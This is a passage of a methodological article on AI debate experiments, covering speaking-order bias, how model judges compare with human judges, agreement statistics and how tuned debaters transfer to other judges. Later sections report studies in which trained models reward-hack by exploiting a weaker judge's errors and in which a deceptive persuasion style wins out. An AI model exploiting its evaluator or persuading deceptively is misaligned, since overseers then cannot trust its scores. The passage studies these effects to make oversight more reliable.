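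The stories differed in their clues. In The Diamond Necklace, the culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet, while the rival wore a suit with large pockets. Participants who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in only 4 of 16. In the two stories with the lowest accuracy, almost nobody gave physical evidence as their main reason.

A lack of clues can't explain the 29% for The Missing Briefcase, since people with no idea would be right about half the time. Something must have led them to the wrong suspect. It may have been the speaking order, but it may also have been the choice of rival, because the researchers used the innocent person whom readers of each story most suspected. The first speaker's case wasn't obviously stronger to every reader, since the language models that screened the debates chose it in only 9 of 24 verdicts on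 the versions without devices. An order effect in people remains plausible, but the study doesn't establish its size.

The study also found that participants sided with the debater using a rhetorical device 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This is the same preference for first speakers counted in another way. It would appear whether the order or the choice of stories caused the preference, so it doesn't confirm that order was the cause.

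The main result is sounder because the researchers gave each device to the first speaker in some versions of a story and to the second speaker in others. The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when it had the device and 49.7% when its opponent had it. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Any general preference for one side of a story affects both percentages, so it cancels out in the difference.

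The same approach would have worked for speaking order, probably with little rewriting. The debaters wrote their speeches in reply to a fixed outline of the opposing case rather than the opponent's actual words, so the researchers could have printed the two sides of each stage in the opposite order. If half of each story's readers had seen each version, the story's difficulty would no longer have affected the comparison.

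Khan and colleagues found only a small position bias in their human judges. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so no debater had the advantage of a reply or an unanswered last word. That might explain part of the contrast with Liu and colleagues' results, as might the four stories. An experiment that showed the same people both simultaneous and turn-by-turn debates could separate these two effects.

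### First speakers in a group without a judge

Xu and colleagues changed only the speaking order and kept the questions and models fixed, so their evidence is much stronger, but it isn't about a judge's verdict. Three models take turns answering a multiple-choice question over four rounds. Each model reads everything written so far and may change its answer whenever it likes. The group's answer is the majority of the final answers.

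Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The researchers ran ten such combinations on 798 questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last. They measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models disagreed when answering alone and the group ended up with one of those two answers, which were about 45% of the total. The group chose the strong model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and on 58.8% when it spoke last.

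Moving the strong model from first to last shifted influence by 21 percentage points but lowered the group's accuracy only from 68.8% to 66.4%. Speaking order affected influence less when the difference in ability was larger. The effect shrank by about four points for every ten points by which the strong model's accuracy advantage exceeded the average.

The order effect probably arises because models give in to what they have already read. A strong model that speaks last responds to two copies of another model, which may already agree with each other. Instructing a strong model in that position to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points. Part of the order effect may therefore come from facing a majority, which wouldn't happen with only two debaters.

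These results measure how a participant's early answer changes what the others later write and vote for. They don't predict that a judge will favour first speakers, because a debater with an assigned answer can't give in like this, and the judge has no answer of its own in the transcript to defend.

Xu and colleagues contrast their work with *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that later viewpoints had more influence. In that study, the agents had written their viewpoints independently, and the researchers changed only the order of the viewpoints in the prompt. The two results can both be right, because reordering finished texts affects how a model reads them, while changing who speaks first also affects what everyone says afterwards.

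### Designing the exchanges

With a model judge and simultaneous debates, full balance requires two debates per question, one for each assignment of answers to debaters. The judge then reads each transcript in both orders and with both sets of labels, giving eight verdicts. The extra verdicts take little compute compared with the debates. The judge should give each verdict in a separate session. If eight verdicts are too many, the experimenter can assign the labels at random for each verdict and still use both orders and both answer assignments.

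Having human judges read the same debate twice isn't a good option, since they will remember it. For each question, some judges need to read the debate in one order and others in the reverse order. Balancing only across questions leaves the same weakness as in the four detective stories, although that weakness matters less with hundreds of questions than with four.

In sequential debates, each debater should speak first in some debates defending each answer. If debaters choose their answers, the experimenter should record the choice and then also run the debate with the answers swapped. If the aim is to compare debaters rather than to study replies, simultaneous debate is usually better because it needs half as many debates.

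Self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, directly measures a judge's position bias. Once the assigned answers are balanced, the speaker in each position should win half the time if there is no bias. Over 400 separate debates, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so if the first speaker wins 61% of them, the judge or the format favours that position. Any ratings from a single speaking order then need correcting before they are used to rank debaters. The judge's overall accuracy may still look normal, because the bias helps the correct answer in half of the debates and hurts it in the other half.

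## Comparing language-model judges with human judges

Researchers often use model judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, but readers of a persuasion score usually want to know whether the debater would persuade people. A model judge can be right as often as human judges, give the same verdict on the same debate, or rank the debaters in the same order, and it can do any one of these without the others.

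### Accuracy, agreement and ranking

Suppose a person is right in 88% of debates and a model judge in 76%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also wrong. They give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.24 = 66.9% + 2.9% ≈ 70%

With these accuracies, the two must agree between 64% and 88% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% therefore shows only that both are usually right, not that they find the same arguments persuasive.

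Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 70% of debates and each chooses answer A half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. That still looks like moderate agreement because kappa corrects for random labelling but not for both judges recognising the correct answer.

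It is better to calculate kappa separately for debates in which A is correct and those in which B is correct. When A is correct, the person chooses it 88% of the time and the model 76%, so they would agree 70% of the time by chance. They agree no more often than that, so kappa is zero. The table compares these judges with an invented pair who have the same accuracies but share more errors.

| Result over 1,000 debates | Independent errors | Shared errors |
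|---|---|---|
| Both right | 669 | 740 |
| Only the person right | 211 | 140 |
| Only the model right | 91 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 29 | 100 |
| Same verdict | 69.8% | 84.0% |
| Kappa within each correct answer | 0 | 0.47 |

Separating debates where A is correct from those where B is correct also avoids mistaking a shared label preference for a shared taste in arguments. Suppose two judges both favour the label A, and each is right 95% of the time when A is correct and 57% when B is correct. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 9.4% of all debates, more than the 5.8% we would expect from their overall accuracy of 76%.

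Human and model judges can also make the same error because of the question itself. If the wrong answer sounds more plausible, both may choose it whatever the debaters write. Asking both judges for an answer before the debate helps to distinguish these errors from errors caused by the arguments.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, people and GPT-4o without a persona were each right about 70% of the time after a debate. They agreed 68% of the time, compared with about 58% if their errors had been independent, so they probably shared some errors.

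Agreement on individual debates doesn't determine whether two judges rank debaters the same way, because rankings depend on total wins. If debater X beats debater Y in 60 of 100 debates before each judge, both judges rank X first, yet they may have given the same verdict in as few as 20 debates. Two judges can also agree on 90 of 100 debates and still name different winners. If X wins 53 debates before one judge, and the other judge differs only by giving ten of those debates to Y, X wins 43 before the second judge.

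### People and GPT-4-Turbo on the same stories

Khan and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of human and model judges. They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and wrote the best explanations. They deliberately made this selection without using the correct answers. In the test phase, these 21 people gave a total of 953 verdicts on 47 questions, across debates and consultancies.

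Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge. The model's figure is based on 47 questions and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The human figure seems more stable, since it stayed between 86% and 92% in the other experiments with GPT-4 models as debaters.

In consultancy, human judges were right 78% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo was right 54% of the time, a gap twice as large as in debate. A model judge that is a tolerable substitute for human judges in one format may therefore be a poor one in another.

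Debate itself helped both kinds of judge by about the same amount, since each was about 28 points more accurate than as a naive judge. (The human baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which makes this comparison approximate.)

Human judges were also under-confident after debates, meaning they were right more often than their reported confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when judging the same transcripts.

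This matters for any persuasion score based on confidence. Suppose a debater wins 70% of its debates before both judges, but people report 75% confidence in their chosen answer and the model reports 98%. The average belief in the debater's answer is then

people: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%

model: 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 2% ≈ 69%

The debater seems more persuasive to the model, although the win rates are identical.

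People's confidence still helped identify reliable verdicts. When the researchers kept only debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several people's verdicts on a question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo had added only 4 points, which suggests that different people repeat each other's mistakes less often than one model repeats its own. Khan and colleagues note that combining verdicts may also have reduced the effect of individual debaters' mistakes.

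The researchers selected judges who agreed with each other, which limits how far these results apply. This selection removed people with unusual tastes, so agreement among the remaining 21 is probably higher than among people in general. A model judge could agree with these judges less often than they agree with each other and still agree with an ordinary reader as often as another ordinary reader would.

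### Two debaters that did equally well before people

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the ratings from their model judges held for human judges. They chose two debaters rated below the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main study, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. The gap between these ratings predicts a win rate of about 69% for Claude.

Across 519 human verdicts on 32 questions, the two models other than GPT-4-Turbo performed very similarly. When two copies of the same model debated each other, people were about as accurate with one model as with the other, and less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. Both models were also less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants. Human and model judges therefore agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest of the three, but the large gap that model judges found between the other two nearly disappeared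 with human judges.

Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Their evidence is indirect, though, because no person judged a debate between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two models can produce the same judge accuracy in self-play even when one is more persuasive.

The consultancy results come closer to a direct comparison, but in the version without a human questioner, a copy of the consultant's own model asked the questions between rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore faced a different questioner than Claude 2.1 did, and probably a weaker one.

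A direct test could be fairly small. If Claude's true win rate with human judges were 69%, about 50 independent debates with balanced answers would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

### A larger gain for people than for models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared how people and models change their answers after reading a debate. The debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, hid no text from the judge. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

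Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the United States funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. After three rounds of debate about the specific statements, the participant chose again.

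The study includes 507 human verdicts from five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. In consultancy, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen people switched to the correct statement and 18 switched away from it. Average confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points in consultancy, compared with 10 in debate.

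The debate group started below 50%, so guessing alone would have raised its accuracy, and its final score of 53 correct out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence that the debates helped, because 19 of the 23 people who switched moved towards the truth. If they had switched at random, 13 or 14 would have done so on average, since more people had started out wrong, and 19 or more would have done so only 1% to 2% of the time.

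The gain was smaller when the researchers repeated the procedure in two other experiments. People read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. Neither increase was statistically significant. The average gain across all three experiments, weighted by size, is about 10 points. People probably did learn from the debates, but 16 points may be an overestimate.

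In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. Of these people, 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but the difference was not significant and the two questions may not have been equally hard.

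Eight models judged the same debates. Each model judged once without an assigned belief, and also with a prompt giving it either the true or the false general statement as its own belief. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate. For people, the last two columns divide the 92 participants by the general belief they already held.

| Judge | No belief supplied | True general belief | False general belief |
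|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
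| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

Without a supplied belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Averaged over true and false supplied beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, and Qwen lost 19. The other averages didn't change significantly.

When researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 to hold a belief, the debate moved both models further towards it, whether it was true or false. But a single consultant moved Claude away from its assigned belief. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, as if it tended to accept whatever the consultant argued.

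For the three small open models, Carro and colleagues also tried demographic personas and a method that adjusts a model's internal activations to resemble those of a chosen character. Debate did not significantly raise accuracy under any combination of these methods.

### How much of the contrast comes from the starting point

The title's contrast between people and models is hard to interpret because the two groups started at such different levels of accuracy. Without supplied beliefs, the five proprietary models were already right 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data, so none of them could have gained 16 points.

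Separating the answers that were wrong before the debate from those that were right makes the comparison fairer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge, no belief supplied | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
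| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

By this measure, three of the five models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and none of the five abandoned correct answers more often than people did. There were few errors, and each model judged most debates twice, once in each order, so the counts aren't fully independent. When a model knows most of the answers, its remaining errors may also differ from ordinary human errors. Still, the table gives little support to a general claim that people correct themselves through debate and models do not. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used for most of their comparisons, was the weakest of the five.

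Supplying beliefs brings average accuracy down to about 50%, but a model that keeps the false answer may be following the prompt's instruction to respond authentically from the assigned perspective. The prompt also included an instruction to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions conflict.

The models also answered more consistently with their supplied beliefs than people did with their own. Before the debate, prompted models gave specific answers that matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The false-belief column therefore compares people who held an opinion loosely with models instructed to defend one.

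The small open models did worse because they favored the first argument, choosing it about 70% of the time when tested without supplied beliefs. In those tests, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. This bias makes their verdicts a poor guide to whether the debate was persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with supplied beliefs.

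In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people and GPT-4-Turbo both started with little knowledge of the stories and gained about equally from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. A cleaner test would replace the hidden story with facts from after the model judge's training, which neither kind of judge is likely to already know.

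Confidence also predicted accuracy better in people than in prompted models. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. In panels of prompted models, confidence was about 10 points higher when an answer matched the supplied belief, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct.

Groups of model copies were also a poor substitute for groups of people. The researchers grouped human verdicts in threes, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with supplied beliefs, it rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not significant, and seven copies gained no more from the debate than three. When the copies discussed the debate, those in the minority often adopted the majority's verdict, whether or not it was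 right.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. An experimenter who wants several opinions should therefore not count ten verdicts from one model as verdicts from ten judges.

### Agreement about the quality of arguments

When judges rate arguments without choosing a correct answer, their accuracy can't be measured, so the natural benchmark is how often people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on argument quality 56% of the time, and the model matched the human majority 72% of the time.

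Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, because a majority vote removes some individual noise. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. If three people each choose the better of two arguments, and any two of them agree 56% of the time, each person is on the majority side 78% of the time, partly because their own vote counts toward the majority.

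A fourth person with similar tastes would match the panel's majority only about 59% of the time. A model that matches the majority 72% of the time would do worse than a panel member but better than this fourth person. The fourth person is the fairer comparison because neither they nor the model voted. To measure this properly, an experimenter can leave out one panel member at a time and compare both that person and the model with the majority of the others.

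Low agreement among people also limits how well a model judge can match them. If people agree on little more than half of the arguments, even the best judge cannot match most individuals most of the time. Averages over many arguments may still be stable enough to compare debaters.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model and human judgements of more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human judgements in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially from that of people. Such a mixed result can easily arise when agreement is measured in different ways. For example, if people rate three speeches 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and a model rates them 4, 4.5 and 5, the order is identical and the correlation is perfect, but the model rates every speech higher than people do. It would be suitable for ranking speeches but not for deciding which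 ones are good enough to use.

### Six models as a screen for human judges

The detective-story study by Liu and colleagues used models to predict which debates might influence people. For each story, the researchers generated one debate without rhetorical devices and sixteen in which one side used a device. Six models of different families and sizes judged every debate. The researchers kept a debate with a device only if at least one model switched to the side using it and none switched away, and otherwise regenerated it.

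People who judged the selected debates moved towards the side with the device by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Comparing this with the models' average movement can't show whether models are more susceptible than people, because the selection rule required at least one of six models to switch in every debate. That rule alone makes the models' average movement at least 17 points.

Random changes in the models' verdicts could also let a useless device through. Suppose a device has no effect, but each model has a 5% chance of switching towards it and a 5% chance of switching away. The chance that a debate passes is

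0.95⁶ − 0.90⁶ = 73.5% − 53.1% ≈ 20%

The researchers would then need about five attempts to get a debate that passes. The human result does not have this problem, because people judged the debates only after selection was complete. It shows that devices chosen with the help of models could also influence people, but it does not show that the screening improved the choice. To test that, people would have to judge some of the rejected debates too.

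The four debates without devices allow a better comparison, since the researchers didn't select them for changes in the models' verdicts. In them, the models sided with the first speaker 38% of the time, while people did so 71% of the time. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of judge, though four debates are too few to say whether it would hold for other stories.

### When a model judge can replace people

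A model judge is easiest to justify for routine comparisons during development, such as choosing between two prompts for the same debater. Mistakes there do little harm if people judge the final version. Khan and colleagues took roughly this approach, using model judges to look for promising debaters and then testing them in a series of smaller human experiments before the main one.

Human judges are still needed when the conclusion is about what persuades people, unless a model's verdicts have already matched theirs on similar debates. They are also needed when a debater has been tuned to win over the model judge, because the tuning may find arguments that appeal only to that model. Comparing the model's verdicts with human ones on earlier debates between untuned debaters wouldn't reveal those arguments.

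The first sample to check should be a random selection of the debates the model judge will score. It should include every debater, each defending both correct and incorrect answers and appearing in both positions. Choosing debates because the model gave confident or surprising verdicts would distort the comparison, as the screening rule did in the detective stories. At least two people should judge each debate independently, so that the experimenter can compare how often the model agrees with a person with how often two people agree with each other.

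The number of debates needed depends on how the experimenter will use the scores. If a person and the model judge the same 200 debates between one pair of debaters and disagree on 30% of them, the difference between the win rates they give a debater has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. So 200 debates are enough to detect a judge with very different preferences, but not to confirm a debater's lead of a few points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,300 debates.

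If researchers can collect only a few human verdicts, it makes sense to start with two debaters that the model judge rates far apart, such as Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and have them debate each other before human judges. If people find the two about equally persuasive, researchers can't safely use the model judge's smaller rating gaps to make claims about human readers.

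## Testing a score on other judges and reporting it

Experimenters often tune a debater before they measure its persuasiveness. They pick the best of several drafts, rewrite the instructions or train the model further, keeping whatever a judge prefers. If the same judge then scores the result, the score includes improvements that appeal only to that judge. Scoring the debater with a second judge that played no part in the tuning shows how much of the improvement carries over to that judge.

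A simple model gives an idea of the loss. Suppose a judge's score for a draft is the sum of two independent parts, q for qualities that every judge values and t for this judge's own tastes and random errors. If both follow a bell curve, the best of sixteen drafts will score about 1.77 standard deviations above the average draft. A second judge values q but not t, so it sees a smaller improvement:

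share that carries over = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of t)

If q accounts for 60% of the variance, about 1.06 of the 1.77 standard deviations carry over and 0.71 are lost. The share that carries over is the same for any number of drafts, so choosing from more drafts increases both the real and the illusory improvement. Training can do worse, because a trained model may write arguments that the original model would never have produced, including ones that exploit the judge's errors.

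### Selecting for one judge and arguing before another

Khan and colleagues tested what happens when one model selects a debater's arguments and another judges the debate. GPT-4-Turbo had done both in their tournament. They reran the same selection and revision strategies with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When copies of a debater argued against each other, the judge was less accurate than before, and its accuracy rose less as the debaters chose from more drafts. The researchers think the two models rank arguments differently, so the draft GPT-4-Base ranks highest may do little to persuade GPT-4-Turbo.

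The test measured judge accuracy, not win rates. The researchers plotted accuracy against skill by reusing the ratings from the original tournament, although they acknowledge that a debater's skill may change with the selecting model. GPT-4-Base may also have been a poor selector for any judge. When the researchers considered using it to estimate confidence in verdicts, its position bias was so strong that it always predicted answer A.

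To tell a difference in taste from poor selection, each model has to both select and judge. In this invented example, two versions of a debater each argue against its single drafts:

| Version of the debater | Win rate before judge A | Win rate before judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A selected the drafts | 70% | 58% |
| Judge B selected the drafts | 57% | 68% |

Each version scores higher with the judge that selected its drafts, so the judges favor different qualities. If B were just a poor selector, the second row would be low in both columns. Each version keeps less than half of its lead over 50% when the other judge scores it.

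Khan and colleagues' experiments with people also offer some indirect evidence. The selecting model changed from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to GPT-4-Base and then to GPT-4-Turbo, and human accuracy after a debate stayed high with all three. But the questions, prompts and word limits also changed, and accuracy was so high that better selection could have raised it only a little.

### What training studies show about transfer

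In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues tested their models on a separate judge. They trained debaters and consultants to persuade a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, then used GPT-4o without fine-tuning to judge versions of the models saved at different points in training. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The researchers suggest that the debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants may have learned what persuaded the GPT-4-Turbo judge in particular.

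Part of that contrast may be statistical, because noise lowers a correlation more when the real differences are small. The debaters' win rates rose from 31% to 67% during training, a range of 36 percentage points, while the consultants' covered only about 15. If noise were the only reason the debaters' correlation was below 1, a range as narrow as the consultants' would reduce it from 0.98 to about 0.89. That is still far above the consultants' 0.51, so the researchers' explanation looks plausible, although the consultants' win rates may also have been noisier.

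A correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean the debaters' gains carried over in full. If every win rate had been half as far from 50% under GPT-4o, so that 67% became 58.5%, the correlation would be perfect even though each lead had halved. GPT-4o also comes from the same developer as the judge used in training, which makes it a less demanding test than an unrelated model.

Reedi and colleagues tested their evolved strategies on new questions but not on a new judge. They started with 35 short instructions in seven styles, including rationality, authority and deception. Over 20 generations, they compared the instructions in debates, dropped the lower-rated half of each style (or the higher-rated half, for one deliberately inept style), and had a model write new variants of the rest. A parallel run selected instructions for helping the judge find the correct answer.

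With three training questions and a seven-billion-parameter model, the instructions selected for truth led to judge accuracy 11.7 points lower on new questions than on the training questions. For the instructions selected for persuasion, accuracy was 2.3 points higher on new questions. With 100 training questions, the difference was less than half a point in both cases. The researchers conclude that competing to persuade leads to more transferable reasoning. Another possible explanation is that only the truth instructions were selected for accuracy on the training questions, so their training accuracy was more likely to be inflated by luck.

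The judge, the debaters and the model that wrote new instructions all came from the Qwen2.5 family. This kept differences between model families from affecting the comparison, but an instruction that exploited a quirk of Qwen2.5 could work just as well on the new questions. In one run, the deceptive style overtook the rational one in the last two generations. A judge from another family would have helped show whether that advantage was specific to Qwen2.5.

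*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how the judge awards it.) The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to decide its reward. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was smaller when a judge awarded them than when a program compared answers with the correct ones. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. A model that does equally well on training problems and new ones may therefore still be exploiting its judge.

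The study checked the judge's verdicts against the correct answers. In the baseline, a model wrote a solution and the judge's approval was its reward. Approval kept rising during training, but the solutions' accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer in this version. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers.

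The advantage of an answer checker over a second judge is that no argument can persuade it. But it works only where someone knows the correct answers, and it measures whether the solver is right rather than whether the critic would persuade anyone else. Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge throughout, so their study doesn't show whether the critic would.

Debate doesn't always protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work with a similar setup in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge. That solver started close to the top score on an easier set of problems. In Kenton and colleagues' own early trials, critics dominated until the team limited the length of the criticism.

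Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, found that choosing among drafts can overfit to the judge even without training, and that further rounds of debate reduced this where it occurred. An extra round also helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. Longer debates may therefore make a score less specific to one judge, but confirming this requires scoring the debates with another judge.

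### Several judges from one family

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, examined this with data from Touché 2025, a competition in which systems look up arguments in a database before replying to an opponent. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated replies on whether they gave the right amount of information, were truthful and well supported, were relevant, and were clear. The organisers' annotators rated them on the same four criteria.

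Ratings from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.84, and those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o averaged 0.77. Judges from different companies weren't independent either, since correlations among all six judges were generally between 0.65 and 0.91 on every criterion except clarity. Seven sets of ratings from a small Llama model correlated with each other at only 0.15 to 0.29. So judges from the same family can disagree often, but when the judge is weak, the disagreement may just be noise.

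Two perfect judges would always agree, so high correlation isn't a fault in itself. The annotators' assessments, however, point to shared errors. In one debate, the user argued that the Earth isn't flat, and the system argued the same thing when it should have opposed the user. The annotators failed its reply on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all four.

The annotators passed only 15% to 18% of the replies that each model passed on truthfulness and support. For a baseline that apparently passed every reply, the figure was 24%. Agreement among the six models was therefore a poor guide to what the competition was meant to measure. The gap doesn't prove that the models were wrong about the facts, because they and the annotators may have understood this broad criterion differently.

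Statistical weighting did little to fix this. Miyaguchi and Johnston estimated each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others and weighted its ratings accordingly. Applied to the six models and some simple measures such as length, this method ranked the eight competing systems exactly as a plain average did. A version that allowed for links between related judges matched the official results only slightly better. If all the judges make the same error, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy.

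The ratings were of single replies, and judges picking the winner of a debate may be more or less alike. But the cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If k judges are equally noisy and r is the correlation between their errors, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Six judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8 reduce noise only as much as 1.2 independent judges, while three judges with r = 0.2 reduce it as much as 2.1. Because r is the correlation between the judges' errors, not their ratings, calculating it requires reliable answers for at least a sample.

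### Giving every judge the same transcripts

In a crossed design, every judge reads every transcript in both orders, so a difference between judges can't be due to one having seen better debates. Suppose four debaters meet in all six pairings on 100 questions, with each debater defending each answer once within each pairing. That makes 1,200 simultaneous debates, and three judges reading each in both orders give 7,200 verdicts. One of the three should be the judge used for tuning, because without it you can't measure how much the tuning inflated the score. The others should come from different model families and not have been used in the tuning.

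A logistic model can then separate the influences on each verdict. It predicts the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For debater a against debater b before judge j:

log-odds that a wins = (sₐ − s_b) + oⱼ × F + c × C + (dⱼₐ − dⱼ_b)

F is 1 if the judge reads a's speech first and −1 if it reads it second. C is 1 if a defends the correct answer and −1 if it defends the incorrect one. The experimenter estimates the remaining terms:

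- The skill difference, sₐ − s_b, is a's advantage averaged over the judges. Multiplying it by 174 converts it to Elo points.
- The order term, oⱼ, is positive if judge j favours the speech it reads first and negative if it favours the second. Each judge needs its own, because position bias varies between them.
- The assigned-answer term, c, shows how much it helps to defend the correct answer. With evenly matched debaters, a value of 0.4 means judges are right about 60% of the time. If some debaters gain more from the correct answer than others, each needs its own value.
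- The judge-by-debater terms, dⱼₐ and dⱼ_b, show whether a does unusually well or badly before judge j. For each debater they add up to zero across the judges.

(Since only differences between debaters count, the experimenter also sets all of one debater's s and d terms to zero. Where nobody knows the correct answer, C can stand for one of the two answers, with a separate c for each question.)

In an invented example with two judges, the skill difference is 0.5, the order term is 0.2 for both judges and the assigned-answer term is 0.4. Debater a has tuned its arguments to judge 1, so the judge-by-debater difference is +0.3 with judge 1 and −0.3 with judge 2. With order and answers balanced, a wins 68% of its debates before judge 1 and 55% before judge 2. Its win rate ranges from 40% to 80% depending on the combination of judge, order and assigned answer. The 68% is correct for judge 1, but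 reporting it alone would mislead readers about how often a wins before other judges.

The judge-by-debater terms can reflect guessing as well as taste. If a judge guesses often, the gaps between all the debaters shrink, so the terms will be negative for strong debaters and positive for weak ones. If only one debater's score shifts, a difference in taste is more likely, especially if that debater was tuned to that judge. A model fitted to only three judges describes those three and can't reliably predict how a fourth would differ.

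### How many debates are enough

For a win rate p from n independent debates,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

When a win rate is near 50%, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 400 debates and 7.3 with 47. Khan and colleagues used these two numbers of questions for much of their work. The 95% margins of error are about twice as large, or 5 and 14 points, so a win rate of 60% over 47 debates is compatible with no difference between the debaters.

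Comparing two win rates takes many more debates, because both are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two independent samples needs

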